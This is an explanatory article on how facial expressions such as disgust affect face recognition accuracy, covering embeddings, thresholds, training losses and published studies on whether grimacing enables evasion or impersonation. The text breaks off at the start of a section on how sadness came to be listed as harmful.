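# Facial expression as a way to evade face recognition

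## How a face recognition system decides who someone is

Face recognition systems automatically compare face images to determine whether they show the same person, or which of many known people an image shows. They are used to unlock phones, speed travellers through border gates and help police look for suspects. Their results depend partly on facial expression. For example, a woman might enrol in a building's entry system with a neutral, passport-style photograph, then later look into the door camera with her nose wrinkled and her upper lip raised, in an expression most people would call disgust. The system could fail to match her to her photograph and keep the door shut, even though the light is good, she wears no disguise and any colleague would recognise her.

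The example is invented, but disgust is a realistic choice. In *Facial Expressions as a Vulnerability in Face Recognition*, Peña, Morales and colleagues (2020) found that faces showing disgust matched the same person's neutral photographs less closely than faces showing any other basic expression, in all three recognition models they tested. The failure could arise at several points between the camera and the door.

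### From camera to decision

The software first detects faces by scanning the picture and drawing a box around each one. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) lists facial expression, changes in lighting and partial covering of the face among the things that can make detection fail. When detection fails, the system has no face to compare. The international standard vocabulary of biometrics (ISO/IEC, 2022) treats this as a "failure to acquire" and leaves it out of the error rates for comparisons. A study that reports only comparison errors can therefore leave out people whose faces the detector never found.

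Next, the software aligns the face by locating landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotating, scaling and cropping the image so that the landmarks fall in roughly standard positions. This removes much of the effect of a tilted head or a distant camera, but it does not undo a facial expression such as a wrinkled nose.

A neural network then converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. The individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose. ISO/IEC says the numbers that any biometric system extracts should be repeatable, varying little between samples from one person, and distinctive, varying a lot between people. Training pushes the network towards both qualities. In the case of the woman at the door, the problem is repeatability, because her face has produced a different list from the one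 on file.

The stored photograph, or the embedding computed from it, is the enrolled image. The new picture is the probe image. To compare them, many systems scale each embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and take the cosine of the angle θ between the two. A cosine of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way, and lower values mean less similarity. Other systems use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance d between the embeddings, for which lower values mean more similarity. For two embeddings a and b of length 1, the two measures carry the same information:

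d² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b) = 2 − 2cos θ

If the entry system requires a cosine of at least 0.50, then d² = 2 − 2 × 0.50 = 1, so the equivalent rule is a distance of at most 1. If the disgusted face has a cosine of 0.45 with the enrolled photograph, its distance is √1.1, or about 1.05, and it fails under either rule.

The cut-off score is called the threshold, and its value means little outside the system that uses it. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) gives the scores for two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 scored the pair at 0.562 and failed to match it. Grother also stresses that the system's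 owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy. A score above it shows that two images are similar enough for that policy, but does not establish that they show the same person.

### Two errors and one threshold

Two images of the same person form a genuine pair, and two images of different people form an impostor pair. ISO/IEC now prefers "mated" and "non-mated" because the older terms suggest intent. Two pictures of the same woman are a genuine pair whether she pulled a face in one of them by accident or to fool the camera.

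A false non-match occurs when the system wrongly treats a genuine pair as two people. A false match occurs when it wrongly treats an impostor pair as one person. With a similarity score and a threshold T, the rates are:

- False non-match rate = the share of genuine pairs scoring below T.
- False match rate = the share of impostor pairs scoring T or above.

Raising T can only add false non-matches and remove false matches, and lowering it does the reverse. The building's owner could let the disgusted employee in by lowering T from 0.50 to 0.40, but the door would also open for any stranger whose score against her record fell between those values. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model, because changing T does not make the system less sensitive to expression.

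### Verification, identification and watchlists

How much each error matters depends on how the system is used. In verification, the system makes a one-to-one comparison to check whether someone is the rightful holder of a phone, passport or staff record. A false non-match shuts out the rightful holder, while a false match admits someone else. People have few reasons to evade verification, since changing their expression to avoid a match would only keep their own phone locked.

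Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the system compares a probe image with a whole database. According to NIST, most algorithms do this by computing a separate score for every enrolled person, sorting the scores and returning those above a threshold. Each extra record is another chance of a false match. If the chance is the same for every record and the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who is not in a database of N people returns at least one wrong person with probability

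1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

If the false match rate is one in a million, a search of 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of producing at least one false match. This estimate assumes that comparisons are independent, which is not fully true, especially for relatives and twins. Still, the chance of a false match grows with the number of records, so a threshold that suits a phone can be too loose for a large search.

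Grother distinguishes two ways of running a search. In an "investigation", the system returns a fixed number of candidates, however weak their scores, and a person reviews them. In a "lights out" search, it returns only candidates above the threshold, and nobody checks the result. In one of his examples, the first two of eight candidates score 3.142 and 2.998. If the second is the right person, a lights out search with a threshold of 3.0 misses them, but a reviewer in an investigation could still identify them.

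Researchers often summarise searches by the rank-1 rate, the share in which the right person comes first in the list. The measure applies only when that person is in the database, and it does not depend on the threshold. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. A system that acts only on strong scores can therefore miss many people despite a high rank-1 rate. The rank-1 rate also tends to fall as the database grows, because each added person could be ranked above the right one.

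British police use both kinds of search. For retrospective searches, they compare a suspect's image with a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes how a trained operator reviews the resulting list of similar faces. Live recognition is a watchlist search. Cameras in a public place capture passers-by, and the software compares each face with a list of wanted people. Most passers-by should match nobody. The system can make two errors, raising an alert for someone who is not on the list or missing someone who is. A wanted person would hope to be missed, so deliberate evasion matters more here than at a phone's lock screen.

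It also matters when someone applies for a second identity document under a new name, because that person needs the system to miss the earlier record.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change search results. For one algorithm that NIST tested in 2019, lowering the threshold from 3.358 to 2.987 raised the share of searches with false positives from 0.03% to 30%. In 2024 a review found that a UK police system suggested wrong people more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. Police chiefs raised the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of fewer leads, as Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports. DESIblitz, citing The Guardian, says that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with potential matches from 56% to 14%. Those figures don't show how many of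 the lost matches were useful leads and how many were wrong.

### What counts as an expression

Most experiments on expression use the six basic expressions as prototypes: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and fear. Neutral is usually a seventh class. The labels are convenient but coarse, since "surprise" may be a slightly raised brow on one person and a wide-open mouth on another.

The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced in the 1970s, describes an expression in more detail by breaking it into action units, each a visible movement of one muscle or a small group of muscles. Raising the inner brow is action unit 1, wrinkling the nose is 9, raising the upper lip is 10 and pulling up the corners of the mouth is 12. A typical disgust face combines 9 and 10. A person coding a face can also record how strong each movement is,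 which a single word like "disgust" leaves out.

An expression in this sense is a configuration of facial muscles, which may not match what the person feels. People smile out of politeness, actors pose disgust on request, and someone who is disgusted may keep a straight face. Recognition software receives only the resulting image. When Peña and colleagues write that recognition models have learned "emotional responses", they mean that a model's output varies with the expression in the picture, not that the model detects or has feelings.

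### Accident, evasion and computed images

Discussions of expression as a weakness often run together three situations.

A person's expression can change without any intent to affect the recognition result, as when someone laughs while walking past a camera or squints at a border gate. Grother includes expression in what he calls the "capture envelope", the range of conditions, such as pose, lighting and blur, within which recognition can be expected to work. A natural expression outside that range causes an ordinary error.

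In the second case, a person chooses an expression to evade recognition. ISO/IEC (2023), the standard on detecting attacks made in front of a biometric sensor, defines such an attack as one intended to interfere with the system's operation. The definition does not require a mask or any other object. An impostor tries to be recognised as another individual, while a concealer tries not to be recognised as anyone the system knows. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) connects concealment with watchlists and gives departing from the standard pose as one method.

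Many researchers use "dodging", "concealment" and "obfuscation" for the same thing, but Petrelli and colleagues reserve "dodging" for being taken for some other person, no matter whom. The most important distinction is between evasion and impersonation, which means being recognised as a particular other person. An evader only has to move far enough from their own enrolled embedding, in almost any direction, while an impersonator has to land close to one chosen embedding, which is a much smaller target. Peña and colleagues concluded that changing expression can hide an identity but can be ruled out as a means of impersonation, because the scores of impostor pairs barely changed with expression. Their conclusion about hiding is safer than the one about impersonation. They tested 230 people, giving 52,670 impostor pairs for each expression, which is too few to show what happens at thresholds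 where only one impostor pair in a million matches. A stable overall distribution of scores also doesn't rule out a chance resemblance between two individuals.

In the third situation, a computer optimises an image against a recognition model. The attacker starts with a picture x and searches for an altered picture x′ that the model will no longer link to the enrolled image r. If f is the model that computes embeddings, a simple version of the task is to minimise the cosine between f(x′) and f(r) while keeping x′ within some limit of x. An attacker with access to the model can calculate how each pixel affects the cosine, adjust the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeat. The altered picture may look unchanged to a person. Attackers can also apply the method to a visible edit, such as a new expression.

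Machine-learning researchers usually reserve "adversarial example" for this third case. A deliberately chosen expression is adversarial in the older, security sense because an adversary is pursuing a goal, even if that person knows nothing about the model and computes nothing. Natural variation involves no adversary, so it is adversarial only in the loose sense that it exposes an input on which the model fails and that someone else could later use on purpose.

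A face recognition system cannot distinguish an accidental grimace from a tactical one when both produce the same picture and the same score, and ISO/IEC notes that automated attack detection cannot infer a person's intent. Experiments in which volunteers pose expressions are therefore informative about evasion even when nobody in them was trying to evade. But an evader can choose which expression to make, so an error rate averaged over all expressions will understate what someone could achieve by always using the most effective one, provided they can identify it without seeing the system's scores.

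## How an expression moves a face away from its enrolled record

Facial muscles pull on the skin, which moves and reshapes the features that a recognition model compares. In a broad smile, the corners of the mouth move outwards and up, the upper teeth show, and the rising cheeks push up the lower eyelids. Surprise lifts the brows away from the eyes and drops the jaw, which lengthens the face. Disgust raises the upper lip towards the nose, wrinkles the bridge of the nose and narrows the eyes, sometimes enough to cover part of the iris.

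Disgust also moves more of the face than a typical smile does. *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions* used software to score action units in faces based on the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, a standard set of posed photographs. Happy faces scored high for pulling the lip corners (4.06) and raising the cheeks (2.88). Disgusted faces scored high for raising the upper lip (3.55) and wrinkling the nose (3.48), and showed lowered brows (1.70) and tightened eyelids (1.28).

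### What alignment leaves in place

Alignment removes little of the distortion an expression causes. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses five points on the face to produce a crop of 112 × 112 pixels, and many later models do the same. The points are usually the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. They have ten coordinates in total, but rotating, scaling and shifting the image adjusts only four numbers (one angle, one scale and two shifts). The software finds the best overall fit, and the rest of the distortion stays in the crop. The fit can even spread the distortion. When a smile widens the mouth, the software may shrink the whole face slightly to bring the mouth corners nearer their standard positions, which also shifts the eyes.

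Shifts like these changed the embeddings of both identity networks tested in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole, 2024), although a network could in principle ignore them. The study used edited photographs of 48 women. Some edits changed the spacing of the face by moving the eyes together or apart, or the mouth up or down. Others kept the spacing and swapped in another woman's eyes or mouth. The researchers compared opposite versions of each face, such as mouth raised against mouth lowered. In both networks, the spacing edits changed the embeddings more than the swaps did, and moving the mouth had the largest effect.

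The spacing edits also changed more of the raw pixels, which explains part of the gap. But between the pixels and the embedding, the effect of spacing grew while the effect of swapped features stayed about the same. That is reasonable for a network trained to separate similar faces, since small differences in spacing help distinguish them. The experiment only suggests that a raised lip can affect the embedding as an anatomical difference would, because sliding a whole mouth up or down is cruder than anything a muscle does.

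In *Understanding of facial features in face perception*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to name 512 people and then blanked out one feature at a time. Average accuracy started at 86.5% and fell by 43 percentage points without the eyebrows, 30 without the eyes, 20 without the mouth and 15 without the nose. A squint hides far less than a blank rectangle, so these figures overstate what an expression could achieve, but they suggest that moving the brows and narrowing the eyes disturbs regions that recognition depends on heavily. Disgust does both and also changes the spacing around the mouth, which may be why it is so disruptive, although neither experiment tested this explanation.

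### How training pulls one person's images together

How these changes affect the embedding depends on the network's training. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from what the designers want. The most successful recognition models use margin losses, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025). ArcFace is a standard example.

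The training data consist of face images labelled by person. For each person the model keeps a centre, a vector of length 1 that it adjusts along with the network. Let θ₀ be the angle between an image's embedding and the correct person's centre, and let θⱼ be its angle to the centre of another person j. The loss for that image is:

L = −log [ exp(s·cos(θ₀ + m)) / ( exp(s·cos(θ₀ + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

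The sum covers everyone else in the training set, and the total loss is the average over all images. The loss approaches zero when the score for the correct centre is far above every other score. The constant s sets how strongly differences between scores affect the loss. The margin m is an angle added to θ₀ to make the correct match look worse than it is. Deng and colleagues used s = 64 and m = 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°.

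Suppose an image lies 62° from its own centre and 75° from the only other centre. Without the margin, the two scores are 64 × cos 62° = 30.0 and 64 × cos 75° = 16.6. The loss is about 0.000001, so training would leave the image where it is. With the margin, the first score becomes 64 × cos 90.6°, or about −0.7, and the loss rises to about 17. Training then moves the image strongly towards its own centre. If the image reaches 35° from that centre, its score with the margin is about 28, the loss is again close to zero and training stops moving it. In effect, each image has to end up roughly 29° closer to its own centre than to any other. In the ArcFace training runs, the typical angle to the correct centre fell from about 90° to about 30°.

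This formula has no term for expression. If the training set contains neutral and disgusted pictures of the same people, the loss pulls each person's pictures together, and the network has to find features that a wrinkled nose doesn't change. If the set contains no disgusted pictures, the loss doesn't depend on where the network would place one. And if a few people always appear with the same grimace, the network can lower the loss by using the grimace to identify them. Peña and colleagues found that most public training sets consist largely of neutral and smiling faces.

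The network applies the same weights to every face, so what it learns from some people's expressions of disgust can carry over to others, including people who were not in its training data. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) came close to testing directly how far it carries over. They fine-tuned ArcFace and a related model, AdaFace, on sets of 10,000 synthetic people. Within each set, only one attribute varied, such as expression, head angle or lighting.

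Tolerance was measured by changing an attribute slightly in many pictures of one person and recording which way each embedding moved. The model still responds systematically to the attribute if nearby embeddings all move in the same direction, and has largely suppressed it if the directions are scrambled. For every attribute, including expression, tolerance rose most when the fine-tuning data had varied that attribute, though varying one attribute also raised tolerance of others to some extent. The faces were computer-generated, and the test measured only the direction of movement, so the result does not show how many real matches such training would save.

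### Expression inside identity networks

Schwartz, O’Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, found that a network well trained to identify faces does not have to discard expression, even though the labels reward it for ignoring expression. They trained one network to name 1,503 people from 28,709 images in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and another of the same design to label seven expressions from an equal number of images. On held-out images from the same sources, the identity network was right 26.5% of the time, compared with 0.06% for guessing, and the expression network was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 14.2% for guessing.

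The researchers then froze both networks and ran them on the Karolinska faces, which show 70 people posing seven expressions. They trained a linear layer on the frozen features to identify either the person or the expression, using two camera angles for training and a third for testing. They repeated the test with a network trained on aerial images of land, an untrained network, and raw pixels.

| Source of the features | Person named correctly | Expression named correctly |
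|---|---|---|
| Identity network | 53.8% | 44.4% |
| Expression network | 20.2% | 53.4% |
| Land-image network | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| Untrained network | 6.1% | 16.5% |
| Raw pixels | 6.3% | 20.4% |

The identity network was not trained on expression labels, but its features supported expression recognition almost as well as those of the network built for that task. Expression accuracy also rose with depth, from 17.6% after the first layer to 23.0% after the second of three blocks of layers and 44.4% after the last. If the network gradually discarded expression information, accuracy would have fallen instead. However, the land-image network reached 33.0% even though its training included no faces, so some of the expression information must come from general-purpose visual features.

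Schwartz and colleagues also tested whether the same features carried information about both identity and expression. In each layer, they found the five directions that best separated people and the five that best separated expressions, and measured the overlap between the two sets. The overlap shrank from layer to layer, so the two sets came closer to being at right angles.

An expression can lower the match score even when the embedding keeps identity and expression separate, because the usual cosine compares the whole embedding. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has an identity part and an expression part at right angles to each other. In two pictures of one woman, the identity part is the same and accounts for 80% of the squared length. If the expression parts of the two pictures are at right angles to each other, they add nothing to the cosine, which is then 0.80 instead of 1. A system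 that compared only the directions of the identity parts would still get 1. An expression can also change the identity part, as when a raised lip resembles a short one.

These were small networks trained on grey images of 48 × 48 pixels, with a plain classification loss and no margin, so they are weak evidence of how much expression a current model retains. Newer work also suggests that face embeddings retain expression. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, studied ArcFace, AdaFace and the newer KP-RPE. Without attribute labels, they fitted a linear map from each model's embeddings to those of general models that link pictures and text. Text queries, including ones for smiling faces, could then find matching people in a collection of face embeddings. With the best recognition models, this worked about as well as using the general models on the photographs themselves.

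Rubab and colleagues also turned the mapped embeddings back into pictures. On seven yes-or-no attributes, including expression, the pictures agreed with the original photographs 76–83% of the time, against 58–63% for control embeddings. These figures pool all seven attributes, so agreement on expression alone may have been higher or lower. Still, a linear map cannot add information about a person, so whatever it recovers must already be in the embedding. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026) found that training a model to discard attributes unrelated to identity improved its verification accuracy, which indirectly suggests that ordinary training leaves some of them in.

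*FED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that edits facial expressions, compared automatic measures with human judgements. ArcFace similarity agreed well with human judgements of whether an edit had preserved identity, but was little better than chance at measuring how much the expression had changed. A linear map can still pick out the few directions that carry expression, but a single cosine mixes them with everything else, so the score is a poor gauge of how strong an expression is. An evader therefore cannot assume that a bigger grimace always produces a lower score.

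### Leaving one region without entering another

Suppose the entry system from earlier requires a cosine of at least 0.50, or an angle of at most 60°. The woman's smiling face is 35° from her enrolled photograph, a cosine of 0.82, so the door opens. Her disgusted face is 62° away, a cosine of 0.47, so the door stays shut. These angles are invented, but they illustrate that an evader needs about 25° of extra movement in almost any direction.

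An impersonator also has to move the embedding in the right direction. To see how demanding that is, we can model different people's embeddings as random vectors of length 1 in 512 dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that one person's embedding lies along the first axis, its cosine with another embedding b is b₁, the first coordinate of b. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average cosine is 0. The squares of b's 512 coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of b₁² is 1/512. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore √(1/512), or about 0.044.

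Almost all strangers are therefore close to 90° apart. A cosine of 0.50 is more than 11 standard deviations from the average, and a random stranger has less than a one in 10³³ chance of reaching it.

Suppose the woman tries to pass as a particular colleague whose enrolled embedding is at exactly 90° to hers. A disgusted expression moves her embedding 62° in some direction. Its cosine with the colleague's embedding is then sin 62°, or 0.88, multiplied by the cosine between the direction of movement and the direction of the colleague's embedding. To reach 0.50, that second cosine must be at least 0.57, which means moving in a direction within about 55° of the colleague's. For a direction chosen at random, the second cosine again has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so a value of 0.57 is about as unlikely as a match between random strangers. The expression therefore almost never makes her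 match the colleague, even though it easily stops her from matching her own record.

### Where real faces depart from the ideal

Real embeddings are more crowded than this. On a set of celebrity photographs that includes profile views, Rubab and colleagues found that the ArcFace cosine between different people averaged 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.12, nearly three times the ideal value. A cosine of 0.50 is therefore only 3.5 standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in 4,000 pairs of different people would reach it. Pairs of the same person averaged 0.49 on these photographs, so a threshold of 0.50 would reject roughly half of them. An operator working with images like these would probably choose a lower threshold, which would make false matches more likely.

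A model can separate different people well on average and still place some of them closer together than chance would. Leroy and colleagues measured one ArcFace model on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a test set of web photographs, and found an average cosine between different people of almost exactly 0. For an ArcFace model that Deng and colleagues tested on the same set, the average angle from a person's centre to the nearest other person's centre was 66.6°, compared with about 80° if the 5,749 people were placed at random. People resemble one another in systematic ways. The embeddings Leroy and colleagues plotted clearly separated men from women, so a stranger of the same sex tends to be closer than a random one. Kim and colleagues point to twins, relatives and unrelated lookalikes as harder cases.

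For a lookalike at 66.6°, a move of 7° straight towards the target would be enough to cross a 60° threshold. A large move in an unrelated direction would take the face further from the target. If the woman's disgust moved her 62° at right angles to the direction of her lookalike, their cosine would fall from 0.40 to 0.19. Impersonation by expression is therefore most plausible between people who already resemble each other, and even then the expression must move the face in a suitable direction.

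Expressions do not move faces in random directions. In the extreme case, if disgust moved everyone's face in the same direction, two strangers who each moved 62° that way would have a cosine of sin² 62° = 0.78 and would match. Mild expressions have a much smaller effect in real models. Leroy and colleagues compared distances between people who shared an attribute with distances between people who did not, and found that smiling or a slightly open mouth made little difference, but their photographs were not labelled for disgust. The impostor scores that Peña and colleagues plotted compare each expression with other people's neutral faces, so they do not show how closely two strangers making the same expression would match. This missing comparison matters most when the enrolled image is itself expressive, as a picture from social media may be.

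Training pulls pictures of the same person towards a common centre, but a deployed system usually stores only one or a few pictures of each person, and these also lie some distance from that centre. In the same ArcFace test, images lay 28° from their own person's centre on average. Two pictures displaced by that much in unrelated directions would have a cosine of cos² 28° = 0.78, which puts them about 39° apart even without a deliberate change of expression. With a threshold at 60°, an expression would need to add only about 21° to prevent a match.

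## What happens to recognition when only the expression changes

To measure what an expression adds to the distance between two pictures, Peña and colleagues used CFEE, a laboratory collection in which 230 people made 22 expressions under even lighting, with a controlled head pose and nothing covering the face. Web photographs are poorly suited to this measurement because a laughing face may also be turned, blurred or ten years older than the picture on file. CFEE has one photograph per person and expression, so comparisons between any two expressions involve the same 230 people.

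### Three models, 230 faces

The researchers ran three pre-trained networks. VGG16 is an older design that stacks small filters in five blocks. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, with shortcuts that let information skip some of them. Both were trained on VGGFace2, a set of 3.3 million web photographs. The strongest of the three, LResNet100E-IR, is a larger ResNet trained on the MS-Celeb-1M dataset with the ArcFace loss. Because the models differ in design, training data and loss, the experiment can show that one tolerates changes in expression better than another, but not why.

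For each pair of expressions, the researchers computed 230 genuine distances, one per person. They used straight-line distance, so a smaller distance means more similar faces. For the impostor pairs, they compared each person with the 229 others, which gives 230 × 229 distances per expression.

A second experiment tested identification. The researchers combined CFEE with CK+, another laboratory collection, for a total of about 16,000 images of 350 people, and added 15,000 celebrity photographs from CelebA to make the search harder. Each query was one photograph of a CFEE participant. For example, when the query was a neutral face and the target was the same person showing disgust, the search succeeded if the target lay closer to the query than any image of anyone else.

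The table gives the average genuine distance and the rank-1 rate for some of the pairings.

| Query | Photograph to find | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | LResNet100E-IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Happiness | 0.77, 96.0% | 0.50, 100% | 0.55, 100% |
| Neutral | Sadness | 0.73, 90.3% | 0.52, 100% | 0.53, 100% |
| Neutral | Anger | 0.86, 77.3% | 0.61, 97.1% | 0.59, 100% |
| Neutral | Disgust | 0.96, 50.3% | 0.67, 94.4% | 0.65, 99.3% |
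| Surprise | Disgust | 0.99, 37.3% | 0.71, 83.5% | 0.70, 99.3% |

In all three models, disgust was furthest from neutral, followed by anger and then fear. Surprise was closest to neutral, or tied for closest, even though it visibly moves the face. The most distant of the 21 possible pairings was disgust with surprise, although on ResNet-50 anger with surprise was just as distant. A plausible reason is that surprise raises the brows while disgust lowers them.

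Peña and colleagues summarise the effect as a variation in genuine scores of up to 40%, which fits the range on ResNet-50, from 0.50 to 0.71. That percentage refers to distance and doesn't directly measure errors. The experiment also lacks a baseline, because CFEE has only one neutral photograph of each person and so the distance between two neutral photographs can't be measured. Some of the 0.51 between neutral and surprise on the strongest model would probably remain if the person's expression had not changed.

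### Why the right person can still come first

On the strongest model, the average distance from neutral rose from 0.51 for surprise to 0.65 for disgust, but the rank-1 rate never fell below 99.2% across all 42 combinations of query and target.

A rank-1 search is a race between one genuine distance g and the distances to everyone else's images. The right person comes first if

g < min(i₁, i₂, …, i_N)

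where i₁ to i_N are the distances from the query to the N images of other people. Suppose the nearest stranger is at 1.10. An expression can then push the genuine distance from 0.51 to 0.65, or even to 1.05, and the right person will still come first.

With a fixed threshold t, a genuine pair matches if its distance g is at most t, no matter how far away the strangers in that search are. Suppose the genuine distances for each expression follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the operator sets t at 0.85. If the average distance is 0.51, about 0.03% of genuine pairs fail. If it is 0.65, about 2.3% fail, nearly 70 times as many. The spread and the threshold are invented, but the averages are the strongest model's results for surprise and disgust. A shift too small to show up in the rank-1 rate could therefore still cause a fixed-threshold system to reject people it should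 accept.

The search was also easier than its size suggests. Coming first among 31,000 images of other people is roughly as hard as passing a threshold that one stranger's image in 31,000 would pass, and many operators want a threshold that only about one in a million would pass. The 31,000 images were also not equally hard to beat. CFEE can have supplied at most 230 × 22 = 5,060 of them, which leaves some 11,000 from only about 120 people in CK+, or around 90 each. CK+ consists of filmed sequences, in which neighbouring frames look much alike. The researchers note that the CelebA photographs are very different from laboratory pictures, which probably makes them easier to beat.

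*Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022) reports how many genuine pairs failed at a fixed threshold, which Peña and colleagues did not. The researchers used Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection that includes smiles, surprise, squints, disgust and screams. They used 64 people to find the threshold that let through 0.1% of impostor pairs, then applied it to 65 others. They enrolled each person with the average embedding of five neutral photographs.

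Two of the four neural networks, ArcFace-100 and Zoo-AttentionNet, missed about 1% of genuine pairs for every expression, including disgust. A third, Idiap-ResNet-50, did about as well except on screams, where it missed 12.3%. The oldest, a version of FaceNet, had high error rates for almost all expressions and missed 49% of screams, not much better than the 59% missed by a method from before deep learning. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues concluded that their best network had practically solved the problem of expression.

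That holds for the conditions they tested, which made recognition easier. The false match rate was 0.1%, a thousand times looser than one in a million. People had marked the facial landmarks by hand, so an expression could not make detection fail or misalign the crop. The stored embedding was also an average of five enrolled photographs, which brings it closer to the centre of that person's embeddings than a single passport photo would.

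The test was stricter than many others because the researchers used one threshold for all expressions, as a working system would. When they repeated their test of head angles with a separate threshold for each angle, the error rates dropped sharply. A study that tunes the threshold to each expression would likewise understate its models' error rates.

### Is evasion easy?

Peña and colleagues call hiding one's identity by changing expression "easy and particularly harmful". When someone grimaces at a camera to avoid recognition, the system has to match a disgusted face to a neutral photograph. In that test, which is not the one usually quoted, VGG16 found the match in 40.4% of searches, ResNet-50 in 90.3% and LResNet100E-IR in 99.7%. A disgusted expression would therefore defeat the weakest model more than half the time, but the strongest only about three times in a thousand.

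When a system uses a threshold, the evader's chances depend on where the operator has set it. If the embeddings have length 1, as distances this small suggest, the strongest model's average of 0.65 for disgust corresponds to an angle of about 38°. In the invented example of the woman at the entry door, her disgusted face was 62° from her enrolled photograph, which would be unusual for that model. With a limit of 60°, the average participant would easily get in. VGG16's average of 0.96 corresponds to about 57°, so a large share of its genuine pairs would probably fail at the same limit.

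The paper also states that expression interferes with recognition at least as much as a disguise does. Its only evidence is one illustration, which is too little to support a general ranking. In it, ResNet-50 compares a reference picture with ten others showing four expressions and six accessories, including a scarf, sunglasses, and a wig worn with a moustache. A result from de Freitas Pereira and colleagues is consistent with the claim: the older FaceNet model they tested missed 29% of genuine pairs with sunglasses and 49% with screams, although the two figures come from different collections. The best network in their tests handled both sunglasses and screams well.

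Changing expression can thus reasonably be called an easy way to evade an old model, but not a strong model under good conditions. Neither experiment tested people who were trying to escape recognition, and most of the expressions were standard ones posed on request. People free to make any face might evade recognition better than those asked to show disgust, for example.

### Is impersonation ruled out?

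The second conclusion Peña and colleagues draw is that expression "does not affect impostor comparisons", so they rule out impersonating someone by changing expression. In the plotted distributions, the impostor scores of ResNet-50 and LResNet100E-IR were practically identical for every expression. VGG16's impostor scores overlapped more with its genuine scores, which they attribute to VGG16 being a poorer model.

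If none of 52,670 independent impostor pairs produced a false match, the true false match rate could still be as high as 3/52,670, or about one in 17,600, at 95% confidence. These pairs are not independent, because the same 230 faces recur throughout, so the true rate could be even higher.

The identification results also suggest that some expressions bring a query closer to photographs of strangers. The distance between two photographs is the same whichever one is the query, so swapping them can change the rank-1 rate only by changing how close the strangers' photographs are. On VGG16, the disgusted photograph ranked first in 50.3% of searches with a neutral query, but the neutral photograph ranked first in only 40.4% of searches with a disgusted query. On ResNet-50, the surprised photograph ranked first in 98.4% of searches with a fearful query, but the fearful photograph ranked first in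 90.5% of searches with a surprised query. The disgusted and surprised queries were apparently closer to strangers' photographs.

The most likely explanation is that the pool included other people's disgusted and surprised faces. The plotted impostor scores leave out comparisons with those faces. The two weaker models therefore probably score two strangers as more alike when their expressions match than when they differ. The strongest model shows no clear sign of this effect.

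A shared grimace increases a person's similarity to everyone who makes it, not just to one chosen target, so it still isn't a practical way to impersonate someone. But it can mislead a search. An investigator who submits a picture of a grimacing suspect to a weak model could get a list headed by an innocent person whose photograph on file shows a similar grimace.

### Does disgust really do the most harm?

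A second study from 2020 also found that disgust was furthest from neutral. *The Effects of Facial Expressions on Face Biometric System's Reliability* (Alrubaish and Zagrouba, 2020) compared the six basic expressions with a neutral face in 36 people. Sadness had the highest similarity to neutral, at 93.9%, and disgust the lowest, at 92.0%. The trade publication Biometric Update covered the study and reported that a look of disgust can contort a face enough to fool biometric systems.

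Alrubaish and Zagrouba calculated these percentages from facial measurements, not from a recognition network's output. They placed 68 landmarks on each face and derived 22 features from them, such as the width of the mouth and the distance from eye to eyebrow. They scored how much each feature shifted between the neutral and the expressive picture, and subtracted the average shift from 100%. The result reflects how much an expression deforms the face, without accounting for anything a network does to compensate.

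Even if the ranking only measures how much each expression deforms the face, disgust may not belong in last place. One table in the paper gives happiness a similarity of 92.4%, which is higher than disgust's. But a second table gives 91.75%, which is lower than disgust's and matches the average of the 22 feature scores the paper lists for happiness. By that figure, happiness deforms the face most, because the width of the mouth changes more in a smile than any other feature does in any expression.

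A smile deforms the face about as much as disgust does, but in all three networks that Peña and colleagues tested, its embedding was much closer to that of the neutral face. Surprise also deforms the face more than fear does but moved the embedding less. The networks have evidently learned to discount some deformations better than others, perhaps because their training photographs contain so many smiles.

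In the same study, a comparison using all 22 features rejected 171 of the 216 genuine pairs at a required similarity of 95%. With only the five most stable features, such as the positions of the eyes and chin, it rejected 34. But features that barely change with expression may also barely differ between people, so the threshold also needs to be tested on impostor pairs.

### How sadness came to be listed as harmful

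*State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a review written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, ranks the expressions differently. It lists sadness and disgust as expressions that may significantly affect comparison scores, and joy and surprise as less harmful.

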